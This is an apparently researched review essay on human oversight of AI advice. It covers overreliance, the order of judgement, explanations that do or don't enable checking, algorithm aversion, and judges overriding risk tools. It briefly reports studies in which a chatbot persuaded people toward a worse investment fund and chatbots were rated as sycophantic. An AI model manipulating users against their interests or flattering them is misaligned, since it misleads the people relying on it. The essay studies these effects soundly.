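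The same data show that when the AI disagreed with clinicians and was wrong, they followed it at most a third of the time. Clinicians and the AI at first disagreed in 499 readings, and the clinicians accepted the AI's recommendation in 395 of them. Sixteen of those recommendations were wrong. The AI must also have been wrong in the 33 readings where a clinician rejected its recommendation and ended up right. So it was wrong in at least 49 of the disagreements, and clinicians followed it in 16 of those. Professors of otology accepted the AI's recommendation in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents.

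### Giving up "I don't know"

In all of these studies, the doctor's task was to give a diagnosis. In practice, a doctor who is unsure can say so, and order another test or ask a colleague. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how an AI that always gives an answer affects whether people say they are unsure.

In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave the answer blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose these questions because the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

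In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult the model declined 6% of the time. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44% and 3%. Refusals also fell from 35% to 1% in the last experiment, where the advice appeared on the screen unrequested, so the drop did not depend on people asking for it.

The extra answers people gave with AI were mostly wrong, and people also gave fewer right answers. When nobody was paid for accuracy, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it, a drop of about two thirds. In one of the experiments, their average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

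Three of the experiments also offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with nothing gained or lost for declining. People then consulted the AI a little less, about 4.5 to 4.9 times in six questions where it had been 5.3 to 5.4. Their accuracy with AI rose by 5 to 7 points, to between 14% and 17%. Refusals rose too in the two experiments that reminded people of the payment at every question, but only to 7% or 8%. In one of these, a typical participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and a typical participant without it about 3 cents. (Losing money is a different kind of pressure from having to justify an answer to somebody.)

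Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants couldn't easily know that. People who have mostly had good answers from chatbots have some reason to expect more, and when the researchers tried the questions on three leading models, the models often answered all but the hardest one correctly. The experiments show how badly people can do when an AI is unreliable and they can't tell from its answers. As the researchers say, it is untested whether "I don't know" becomes just as rare when the AI is usually right.

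For accountability, the fact that users say "I don't know" less often may matter more than their wrong answers. A colleague or a patient has a reason to look again when a user admits that she is unsure, but not when she is wrong and 76% confident.

### Judging before or after the AI

If people find it so hard to disregard an AI's answer once they see it, an obvious precaution is to have them decide first. But officials often see the system's assessment first, then confirm or change it without ever stating their own view.

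In the first experiment of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw an AI's assessment, which the researchers had invented. It fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group gave their own judgement before seeing the assessment, while the other first confirmed or changed the assessment and then gave their own judgement.

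In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the wrong assessment gave the verdict that the statements supported, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. Most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the assessment too. In the final decisions, 43.2% of that group gave the right verdict, compared with 34.2% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

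Only 25 of the 150 people (16.7%) ended up with the AI's assessment when they confirmed or changed it, and 58 gave the right verdict. The other 67 must have chosen "medium". So for most of the people it misled, the wrong assessment created enough doubt to make them abandon the right answer, but not enough to make them adopt the AI's. A study that counted only agreement with the AI would have missed these people.

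The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used clearer statements and a scale from 0 to 100 for people's own judgements. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for people who had already seen it. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the average was 80 for people who judged first and 71 for those who had seen the assessment. Again, the order made no difference once everyone had seen the assessment. About 30% of each group were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

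Other experiments give more support to having people answer before they see the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues cite one on choosing healthier meals, in which people who answered first followed wrong advice less often and did better. In the image-classification data that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people who answered first also followed advice less often. Perhaps people are better able to stand by a first answer when they can check it against something they know, such as what is in a photograph, than when they have to weigh one witness against another. Agudo and colleagues conclude that the person should judge first, the AI should offer a second opinion, and a third party should settle disagreements. Recording the first judgement would at least let a tribunal see whether the AI had changed the person's mind.

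### What happens over many cases

People who work with a system for months should in principle learn how good it is. Most of the experiments above were too short for that, and many gave participants no feedback.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed doctors the result of each treatment decision immediately. In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors treated 60 imaginary patients who had a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it.

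The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the "less sensitive" ones. Not treating the other 44% of the "less sensitive" patients was a serious mistake, because the drug would have raised their chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. At the end, the doctors rated how well the drug worked on a scale where the right answer was 50 for everyone. Their ratings averaged 51 for the "less sensitive" patients and 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" ones.

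The doctors were therefore about right for the patients they had treated selectively, but too optimistic for those they had treated almost automatically. This is probably because only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients went untreated. By acting on the label, the doctors left themselves too few untreated patients for comparison to see that it was wrong. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and the doctors did not notice that either.

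Long practice with a system may also make people less attentive. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues suspected that some of the overreliance found in experiments comes from their design, since participants often do 20 to 50 similar tasks in a row. They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation, with an AI prediction shown above the text. The predictions came in ten blocks of five, with one wrong in each block.

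Among people who did all 50 biographies in one session, the fitted rate of agreement with the AI's wrong predictions rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last. People also spent less time on each biography as the session went on. Boredom could explain both changes, but so could growing trust in an AI that was right four times out of five.

To test whether fatigue made people rely more on the AI, Zhang and colleagues had another group do one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. This group did not rely on the AI less, and by one analysis it relied on it more. However, its members complained about the number of sessions, so the short sessions may have been just as tiresome. Whether fatigue affects reliance in other experiments is a good question, but this study, with 47 people in four conditions, does not answer it.

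Even if long series of cases inflate overreliance, the results would still be relevant to some work. A radiologist in a screening programme reads one mammogram after another, which is more like working through 50 biographies than a single difficult case.

### Why no single rate carries over to work

The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people followed, for the studies that allow such a figure.

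| Study | Users | Errors | Wrong outputs followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skitka, first experiment | Students | Planted | 65% |
| Skitka, second experiment | Students | Planted | 54% |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | Lay people | Planted | 17% |
| Zhang and colleagues, single session | Lay people | AI's own | About 47%, rising to 60% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Family doctors | AI's own | 57% (40% when hidden) |
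| Spitzer and colleagues, single diagnosis | Radiologists | AI's own | 25–31% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, ranked list | Radiologists | AI's own | 63–80% |
| The middle-ear study | Ear specialists and trainees | AI's own | At most 33% |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so their average would mean very little. The middle-ear figure covers only cases in which the clinician had first given a different answer, while most of the others include people who would have made the same mistake alone. Agudo and colleagues' figure leaves out everyone who chose "medium". Sánchez likewise declined to combine the medical studies of harm into one estimate because they differ in mechanism and design.

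None of these rates measures how often wrong advice leads to a wrong decision at work, because that also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Users of a hospital system that errs in one case in a hundred have far fewer chances to follow wrong advice than participants in these experiments did, though they may also stop checking because the system is so rarely wrong. Some systems in use have performed very poorly. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals had installed before it had an independent test. In that test, it missed two-thirds of the cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

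There is less evidence from ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't, so the doctors were probably not copying its assessments wholesale. But the comparison covers all the notes together and doesn't isolate the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

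Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues, who modelled their experiments on it, cite a finding that officials depart from its assessment only 3.2% of the time, and contrast this with the low compliance they saw in the laboratory. They also note that only 18% of the inmates it classed as high-risk reoffended. The other 82% were not necessarily misclassified, since a person can be at high risk and still not reoffend.

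The contrast with the laboratory is also less sharp than it looks. In the experiment, 16.7% of people accepted a wrong assessment, whereas the officials agreed with 96.8% of all assessments, right and wrong. If the officials accept every right assessment, 96.8% agreement means that they also accept 36% of the wrong ones when the system is right 95% of the time, and 68% when it is right 90% of the time.

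## Do people check AI outputs, and do explanations help them check?

Officials who agree with 96.8% of a system's assessments may be checking every one and finding it sound, or they may not be checking at all. Few experiments record whether people check, so researchers mostly study checking indirectly, by making it easier, harder or better paid and seeing whether that changes how many wrong outputs people follow.

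### When checking is worth the trouble

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice rather than an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. A user can do the task herself, verify the AI output or accept it unchecked. She weighs the effort of each option against what she stands to gain, perhaps without noticing. For example, people rarely send their boss an automatic reply to an important email without reading it first, because a bad reply would be embarrassing and checking it takes seconds.

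Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this trade-off in words, but a simplified version fits in one line. Checking is worthwhile for the user if

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, L is what an uncaught mistake would cost the user, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a doctor can check a dosing program's output against the morning's blood test, which takes her one minute to find. The program is wrong for one patient in 20, the blood test reveals 80% of its mistakes, and each uncaught mistake creates an hour of extra work for her. Checking then saves her 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes per patient on average, which is more than the minute it takes. If the program is wrong for only one patient in 100, checking saves her about half a minute, so she saves time by skipping it.

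L is the doctor's loss. The patient may lose far more than an hour, but that affects the doctor's calculation only if she cares about the patient, as most doctors do, or expects to answer for the dose. Accountability could therefore encourage checking by raising L, which is relevant to Kupfer and colleagues' recruitment experiment.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee AI becomes more difficult and expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. The arithmetic in the dosing example shows why. When the program is wrong one time in 20, the one-minute check is worthwhile if an uncaught mistake sets the doctor back more than 25 minutes. When it is wrong one time in 100, the threshold is 125 minutes. A hospital that switched to the better program would have to make the consequences of uncaught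 mistakes five times as severe for its doctors to keep checking worthwhile.

### Testing the idea with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits they could reach from the start of a maze. An AI suggested an exit, and the researchers set its accuracy at 80%. Some participants also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

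Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the size of the maze in one experiment. When people saw only the AI's suggested exit, they accepted more wrong exits in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10. Highlighting the path made no detectable difference at either size, but in 50-by-50 mazes it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. They think this is because solving a small maze takes about as much effort as tracing the highlighted path, while in a large maze the highlighting saves people a long search.

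The form of the explanation also mattered. People who got the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") had to trace it through the maze themselves. They followed more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path highlighted, and about as many as people who got no explanation. When the path turned blue as soon as it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion.

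People also followed fewer wrong AI suggestions when they earned more for a correct answer. In an experiment with 114 people, each correct maze earned 1 cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to read.

These results are good evidence that effort and reward affect overreliance, at least in a task where checking works. Mazes suit the theory unusually well because anyone can see that a path through a wall is wrong. Hotel reviews are harder to check, since rereading one may not show whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel. That could be why the threat of losing money didn't slow people down in Haduong and Smith's study. In the formula, q would be close to zero, so a larger L would hardly matter.

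### Explanations that allow a check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. They consider it much less important that the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its output. A faithful description may help an engineer debug the system, but a user wants to know whether this particular output is right.

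Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to solutions of a well-known class of mathematical puzzles, which are hard to solve but quick to check. For example, finding out whether three colours are enough for a large map, with no two neighbours the same, can take an enormous search, but checking a finished colouring only takes one look at each border. Similarly, the AI can do the slow search for a path through a maze, and the person can quickly check the path it finds. If that path crosses a wall, the person knows it fails, but another path may still lead to the same exit.

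Most explanations in this research instead list the factors or highlight the words that most influenced the output. A dosing program might correctly show that kidney function influenced its recommendation most, but that wouldn't tell the doctor whether 10 milligrams was the right dose. If the program showed the date of the kidney test it had used, she would see at once that a newer result existed.

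Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's recommendation and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five tasks where the explanations allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, it also did better when people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score without an explanation.

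However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations counted as verifiable. The five successful tasks also differed from the rest in other ways, since most were questions with a definite answer that somebody could look up. Fok and Weld's standard for success is as strict as Schemmer and colleagues', so an explanation could help people a good deal and still not meet it.

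Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) later tested the idea with language models, which usually give reasons for an answer without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, they first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. These people looked for sources and became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself. The researchers then gave 308 people difficult factual questions, with answers attributed to a fictional model called Theta. They had prepared these answers in advance with real systems, and they varied whether each answer was right, whether it had supporting details and whether it had links to sources.

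Supporting details made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Sources also made people more likely to follow right answers, though by a smaller amount, and less likely to follow wrong ones. This is roughly what Fok and Weld would predict, because sources link to independent information and supporting details don't. Both made people more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

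People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 did, than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. Checking for contradictions takes little effort because the user only has to read the text. But these contradictions arose naturally in three explanations, so something else about those questions may have made people doubtful. A newer model may also contradict itself less often and still be wrong, and its users would then lose a warning sign.

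### Reasons that persuade without helping

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested language-model explanations in a field experiment at MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures tackling social problems. They asked 72 experts and 156 community volunteers to screen 48 entries to a 2024 global health challenge, deciding whether each met the minimum standard for the next round. Sometimes the screeners worked without AI, sometimes they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, and sometimes they also saw a written rationale (a "narrative explanation").

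Screeners with AI failed entries 9 percentage points more often than screeners without it. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with a narrative. The narrative made no significant difference when the criterion was objective. This also fits the argument about verification, since a screener can look up a factual requirement in the application but has nothing to check a judgement of quality against. Experts were as susceptible as other screeners.

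The abstract for a November 2026 talk on the study, which appears in TECHNIS's *Current Seminar*, reports that recommendations alone improved screeners' decisions, as judged against an independent panel of experts. Recommendations with narratives did not, although screeners followed them more often. Screeners were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, so they rejected more entries that the panel would have let through.

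The finding about quality differs between versions of the research. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper on the same experiment, covered 3,002 screening decisions and reported that both kinds of AI help led to better screening than no AI. In both versions, narratives brought no improvement over recommendations alone. It is less certain whether narratives also cancelled the benefit of the recommendations, because the result seems to depend on the analysis.

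Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary of the research, reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time with either kind of AI help. Screeners who never saw GPT-4's recommendations reached the same verdict 54% of the time, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. If both 75% figures are right, narratives can't have raised total agreement by much, but they probably changed which recommendations people followed.

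*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the researchers think narratives suppress "productive overrides", in which a person spots and rejects a bad recommendation, because persuasive text replaces checking. The 2025 working paper has some evidence on this from recordings of mouse movements and clicks. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on its assessment were more likely to overrule it, particularly if there was a narrative. But people who already disagreed may have clicked more to find support for their view, so the recordings don't show that a closer look changed anyone's mind.

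This task also lacks the kind of right answer that a maze has. The panel had four experts, and nobody knows whether the entries they preferred would have done more for global health. Still, disagreement with such a panel is a serious matter for a screener who has to defend a rejection.

AI explanations may also cause problems in medicine. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which family doctors and lay people assessed skin images. Adding explanations to the AI's recommendations appeared to do more harm than good in some situations.

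### Opposing effects in one experiment

An explanation might help people notice an AI's mistakes but also make them trust it too much. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for both effects in an online experiment with 200 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could change each answer after seeing the AI's. About half of the participants also saw how much each feature had contributed to the AI's answer. The AI was normally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it gave the wrong answer for half of the cars.

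People's answers got slightly worse with this AI. On average, it led each participant to correct 0.6 wrong answers and give up 1.0 right answers.

Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Among people who trusted the AI equally and gave it an equal share of responsibility, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer of their own right answers (standardised effect −0.255). But people who found it more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and hold it more responsible for the result, and both of these went with giving up more right answers. These two indirect effects added up to +0.428, making the total effect +0.173. Overall, people who found the AI more transparent followed more of its wrong answers and, by almost the same amount, more of its right ones.

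The finding about responsibility suggests that an explanation could make users feel less responsible for checking the decision, but the evidence is weak. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the task, when people who had just adopted several of the AI's answers had a reason to call it competent. Ratings of transparency and trust were also correlated at 0.77, which makes their effects hard to separate.

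The explanations themselves had very little effect on people's decisions. Their correlation with the number of right answers people gave up was 0.105, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 200. Multiplying the links in the model (0.192 × 0.173) gives an even smaller figure, about 0.03. The opposing effects may be real, but on this evidence they mostly reflect differences between people who found the AI clear and people who didn't.

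Other designs try to make the user think about the alternatives. In an experiment with 628 people, Gajos and his colleagues at Harvard used explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the choice a person would probably have made. These improved people's own decision-making skills more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested "evaluative" AI, which sets out evidence for and against the options, on people reporting illegal online content under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Compared with conventional explanations, it reduced the damage that AI errors did to people's accuracy, and it helped more when the AI was nearly right than when it was further off. It did not reliably improve the reasons people wrote for their reports, so a user could make a better decision with such a system without being better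 at justifying it.

### Choosing not to look

Checking takes time and effort, but it can also be unwelcome because of what it might reveal. In *Preference for Explanations*, a study summarised by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the economist Alex Chan asked participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender. They reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans, using an AI that predicted which borrowers were riskier. They were happy to use the predictions but often chose not to see the explanations, which could have revealed that race or gender had influenced the AI.

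Rand (2026) reports in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* that participants were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on the loan being repaid. A loan officer paid this way profits from an accurate prediction, whatever it is based on. If she learns that it is based on race, she has to give up some of the money or knowingly discriminate, a choice she can avoid by skipping the explanation.

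This complicates the cost-benefit account. Raising the stakes made people more careful in the mazes, where checking could only help them earn more. But in the loan experiment, paying people for results gave them a reason to avoid a check that might have protected someone else. If a bank pays its officers based on repayment and also relies on them to catch discrimination, it is asking them to act against their own interests. An officer who never opened the explanation can tell a rejected applicant little about the reasons for the decision, though she may still prefer not to have read it.

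Seeing an explanation doesn't guarantee a better decision. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people read short biographies and an AI predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. People overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" than when it highlighted words about the job. They suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. A highlighted "she" shows that the AI used gender, but the AI's answer may still be right. Explanations also don't always increase compliance. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes research in which people questioned an algorithm's advice more when they could see how it worked.

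### Checking in everyday work

Many workers say they sometimes use AI output without checking it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. In a 2026 survey by Sonar, 96% of programmers said they did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in that gap. The other 52% can also include programmers who check most AI-written code but not all of it.

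People may also misremember how carefully they check, or prefer not to admit it, so records of behaviour are more informative, though scarcer. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had both kinds of evidence for 16 experienced programmers. Three-quarters of the programmers said they read every line of code the AI wrote. Screen recordings showed that, when the programmers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Both could be true, because the recordings can't show how many lines someone read in that time. The programmers were also working on projects they knew well, with tools that wrote much less code at once than current ones do.

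The Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search page included an AI summary, they clicked on one of the summary's sources in about 1% of visits. Some will have known the answer already or checked it elsewhere, and many searches are too trivial to be worth checking. Still, the low figure is a reason for caution about Kim and colleagues' results, because their participants had a difficult question to answer and a study to complete, while somebody searching at home or at work can read the summary, notice its sources and move on. Unchecked AI output has even ended up in court filings, where an opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes.

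## When do people override AI advice or stop using it?

A doctor who finds a mistake in a dosing program's recommendation has to choose a dose for this patient and decide how to treat the program's next recommendation. She can override it this once, stop using it, or use it less, either by opening it for fewer patients or by giving its numbers less weight. Overriding the program is different from rejecting it, because a doctor who overrides it twice a week is still consulting it.

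Overriding advice, using it less and stopping altogether each require a different kind of record. A single case can show an override if the system stores its recommendation alongside the doctor's decision. Detecting a decline in use requires tracking over time how often she opens the program or how far she adjusts her numbers towards its recommendations. Stopping is the hardest to observe, because a doctor who hasn't opened the program for three weeks may have given up on it, gone on holiday or had no patient who needed the drug. Experimenters avoid this ambiguity by making people choose, for example, whether their bonus will depend on an algorithm's forecasts or their own.

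### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had first seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had also seen it do better than the human forecaster. The paper gave this behaviour its name.

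Participants had to use the model's forecasts for every case or for none, so someone who doubted a few forecasts could not override just those. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, found that more people were willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Some of the aversion may therefore be reluctance to give up control over the final decision. If so, doctors at a hospital that forbids overrides might stop using the program where they can.

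By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible if people trust algorithms at first and lose that trust when they see mistakes.

### Disliking AI advice and following it anyway

People's stated views of AI advice are a poor guide to how they use it. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) reported two experiments at City, University of London, with 138 and 578 people. Participants played an investment game with money at stake for 32 or 26 rounds. In each round, they chose how much to invest, saw advice from an AI or a human advisor, and then made a final choice.

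Participants first rated their preference for advisors from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). In the first experiment, they averaged about 57, a slight preference for humans. They then moved 43% of the way towards the advice on average, and whether it came from an AI or a human made no detectable difference. The second experiment had the same results. The exception was people with strong preferences, who gave more weight to the advisor they preferred, a point Musso repeated in a 2024 summary of the two experiments. People's intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference for an advisor did.

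Musso's experiments gave participants advice whether or not they wanted it, so they measured how much weight people gave AI advice, not whether they would have asked for it. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) tested both in three experiments with 1,176 people. Participants given ChatGPT's investment recommendations followed them more often, and were more satisfied with them, than those given a financial professional's. But when people could choose their advisor, most chose the professional. According to the paper, this was because they were unsure what AI could do until they saw its recommendations. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that people also viewed AI's ethical advice more favourably once they had seen how good it could be.

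The same investment experiments showed a weaker version of the effect Dietvorst and colleagues found. The advantage of AI advice shrank when people saw partway through how their investments were doing. A sound investment can lose money in any given month, so an investor who drops an advisor after a bad month may be reacting to luck.

Dislike of AI therefore seems to matter more when people decide whether to consult it than when they already have its advice. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) doesn't fit this pattern. It reports that 3,600 Americans preferred human expertise when shown forecasts of the S&P 500 share index from human analysts, AI systems or both. People with higher AI literacy responded more to the AI forecasts.

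People can also approve of an AI advisor without being influenced by it. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people discussed a real donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the groups, including the group without advice, although a survey alone would have suggested that the AI had swayed participants.

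People can also fail to override AI advice when they have good reason to. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when people learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the sale. Human advisors with an incentive to promote a fund also influenced people, but significantly less.

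### What leads a user to reject an output

Counting overrides doesn't show why they happened. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted someone's income from a table of facts or occupation from a short biography. An AI gave its own prediction with one of two kinds of explanation. The researchers use "intuition" to mean any beliefs people bring to a decision, whether from knowledge, experience or a sense of pattern.

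They found three ways people came to override the AI. Some already had a strong view that differed from the AI's answer. Others read the explanation and thought it gave weight to the wrong things. Others suspected that the AI would handle this kind of case badly. A doctor might similarly reject a dose because she is sure it should be 6, because the program lists the patient's height as its main reason, or because she knows the program can't see this morning's blood test.

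Explanations that scored each feature's contribution to the AI's prediction increased overreliance and did not improve people's decisions compared with working alone. When explanations instead showed two similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each, people did better than they or the AI did alone. Seeing that the AI got a similar case wrong gives users an obvious reason to doubt it, and they don't have to work out how it weighs features.

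The accuracy results are only exploratory because the study had so few participants. An earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found that examples did less for appropriate reliance than feature scores did. Among the participants, 73% had graduate degrees and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning, so they may have known more than most users about where an AI is likely to fail. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that thinking aloud may make people more engaged.

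People who reject an AI's output may still be less confident afterwards. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School. After a short conversation with another player, each participant decided how much money to give that player and predicted how much the player had given them. Participants rated their confidence, saw an estimate they believed came from an AI, then made a final prediction and rated their confidence again. The researchers had actually set the estimate themselves, above or below the participant's own prediction.

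Confidence fell after the advice, and it fell more among people who rejected it. They may have taken the disagreement seriously even though they kept their answers, so an override is not necessarily a sign of stubbornness. The difference could also arise because people who moved towards the estimate found the new agreement reassuring. The study had no group without advice, so some of the fall may come from asking people to think about the same question again.

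The experiment also compared people whose confidence matched their accuracy with people whose confidence did not. In the first group, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. In the second group, confidence made less difference to whether people took the advice. Overriding advice when confident is a good policy only for people whose confidence matches their accuracy, and it is hard for people to learn whether theirs does without finding out how their past decisions turned out.

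### Judges who override an algorithm

Bail judges rarely find out in full whether they were right to override an algorithm. They decide whether a defendant goes home before trial or waits in jail, and in many American courts an algorithm predicts the risk that the defendant will commit pretrial misconduct, such as failing to return to court. If an algorithm recommends releasing 80 of 100 defendants, a judge might also release 80, but jail ten it would have released and release ten it would have jailed. On accuracy alone, her overrides were worthwhile if the ten she released commit less misconduct than the ten she jailed would have. But nobody can observe what the ten she jailed would have done if released.

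Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a method for comparing each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would have made. Cases reach judges more or less by chance, so stricter and more lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behaviour of people whom lenient judges released to estimate how comparable people jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released. The data came from one American city and began in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

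When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have. Most judges' overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and the 2022 version of the paper gives some evidence of why. These judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm did not have and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides, and even a judge with a poor record will have made some good overrides. The standard is also narrow, since a judge may release a defendant despite a high predicted risk of misconduct because he has a job to lose or children at home, and this counts against her if he then misses a hearing. Still, such reasons can't easily explain overrides that look random. A judge also can't easily find out that she belongs to the 90%, because her mistakes are visible only when she releases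 someone.

Professionals do not always make an algorithm's advice worse. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment with a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice over which a banker had the final say. Giving bankers the final say did not lower the quality of the advice, which suggests that the judges' record may not carry over to other kinds of work.

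### Recommendations that make a decision easier to defend

A recommendation may change a judge's decision without telling her anything new about the defendant. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* tests this in Kentucky, where judges saw an algorithm's risk scores both before and after June 2011. That month, they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off, according to the study summary in Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023). If decisions changed in June 2011 for defendants just below the cut-off but not for those just above it, the recommendation is the likely cause.

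Recommendations for lenient bail increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40% in relative terms. For example, if judges had been lenient in 30 of 100 such cases, they would now be lenient in 39 to 42.

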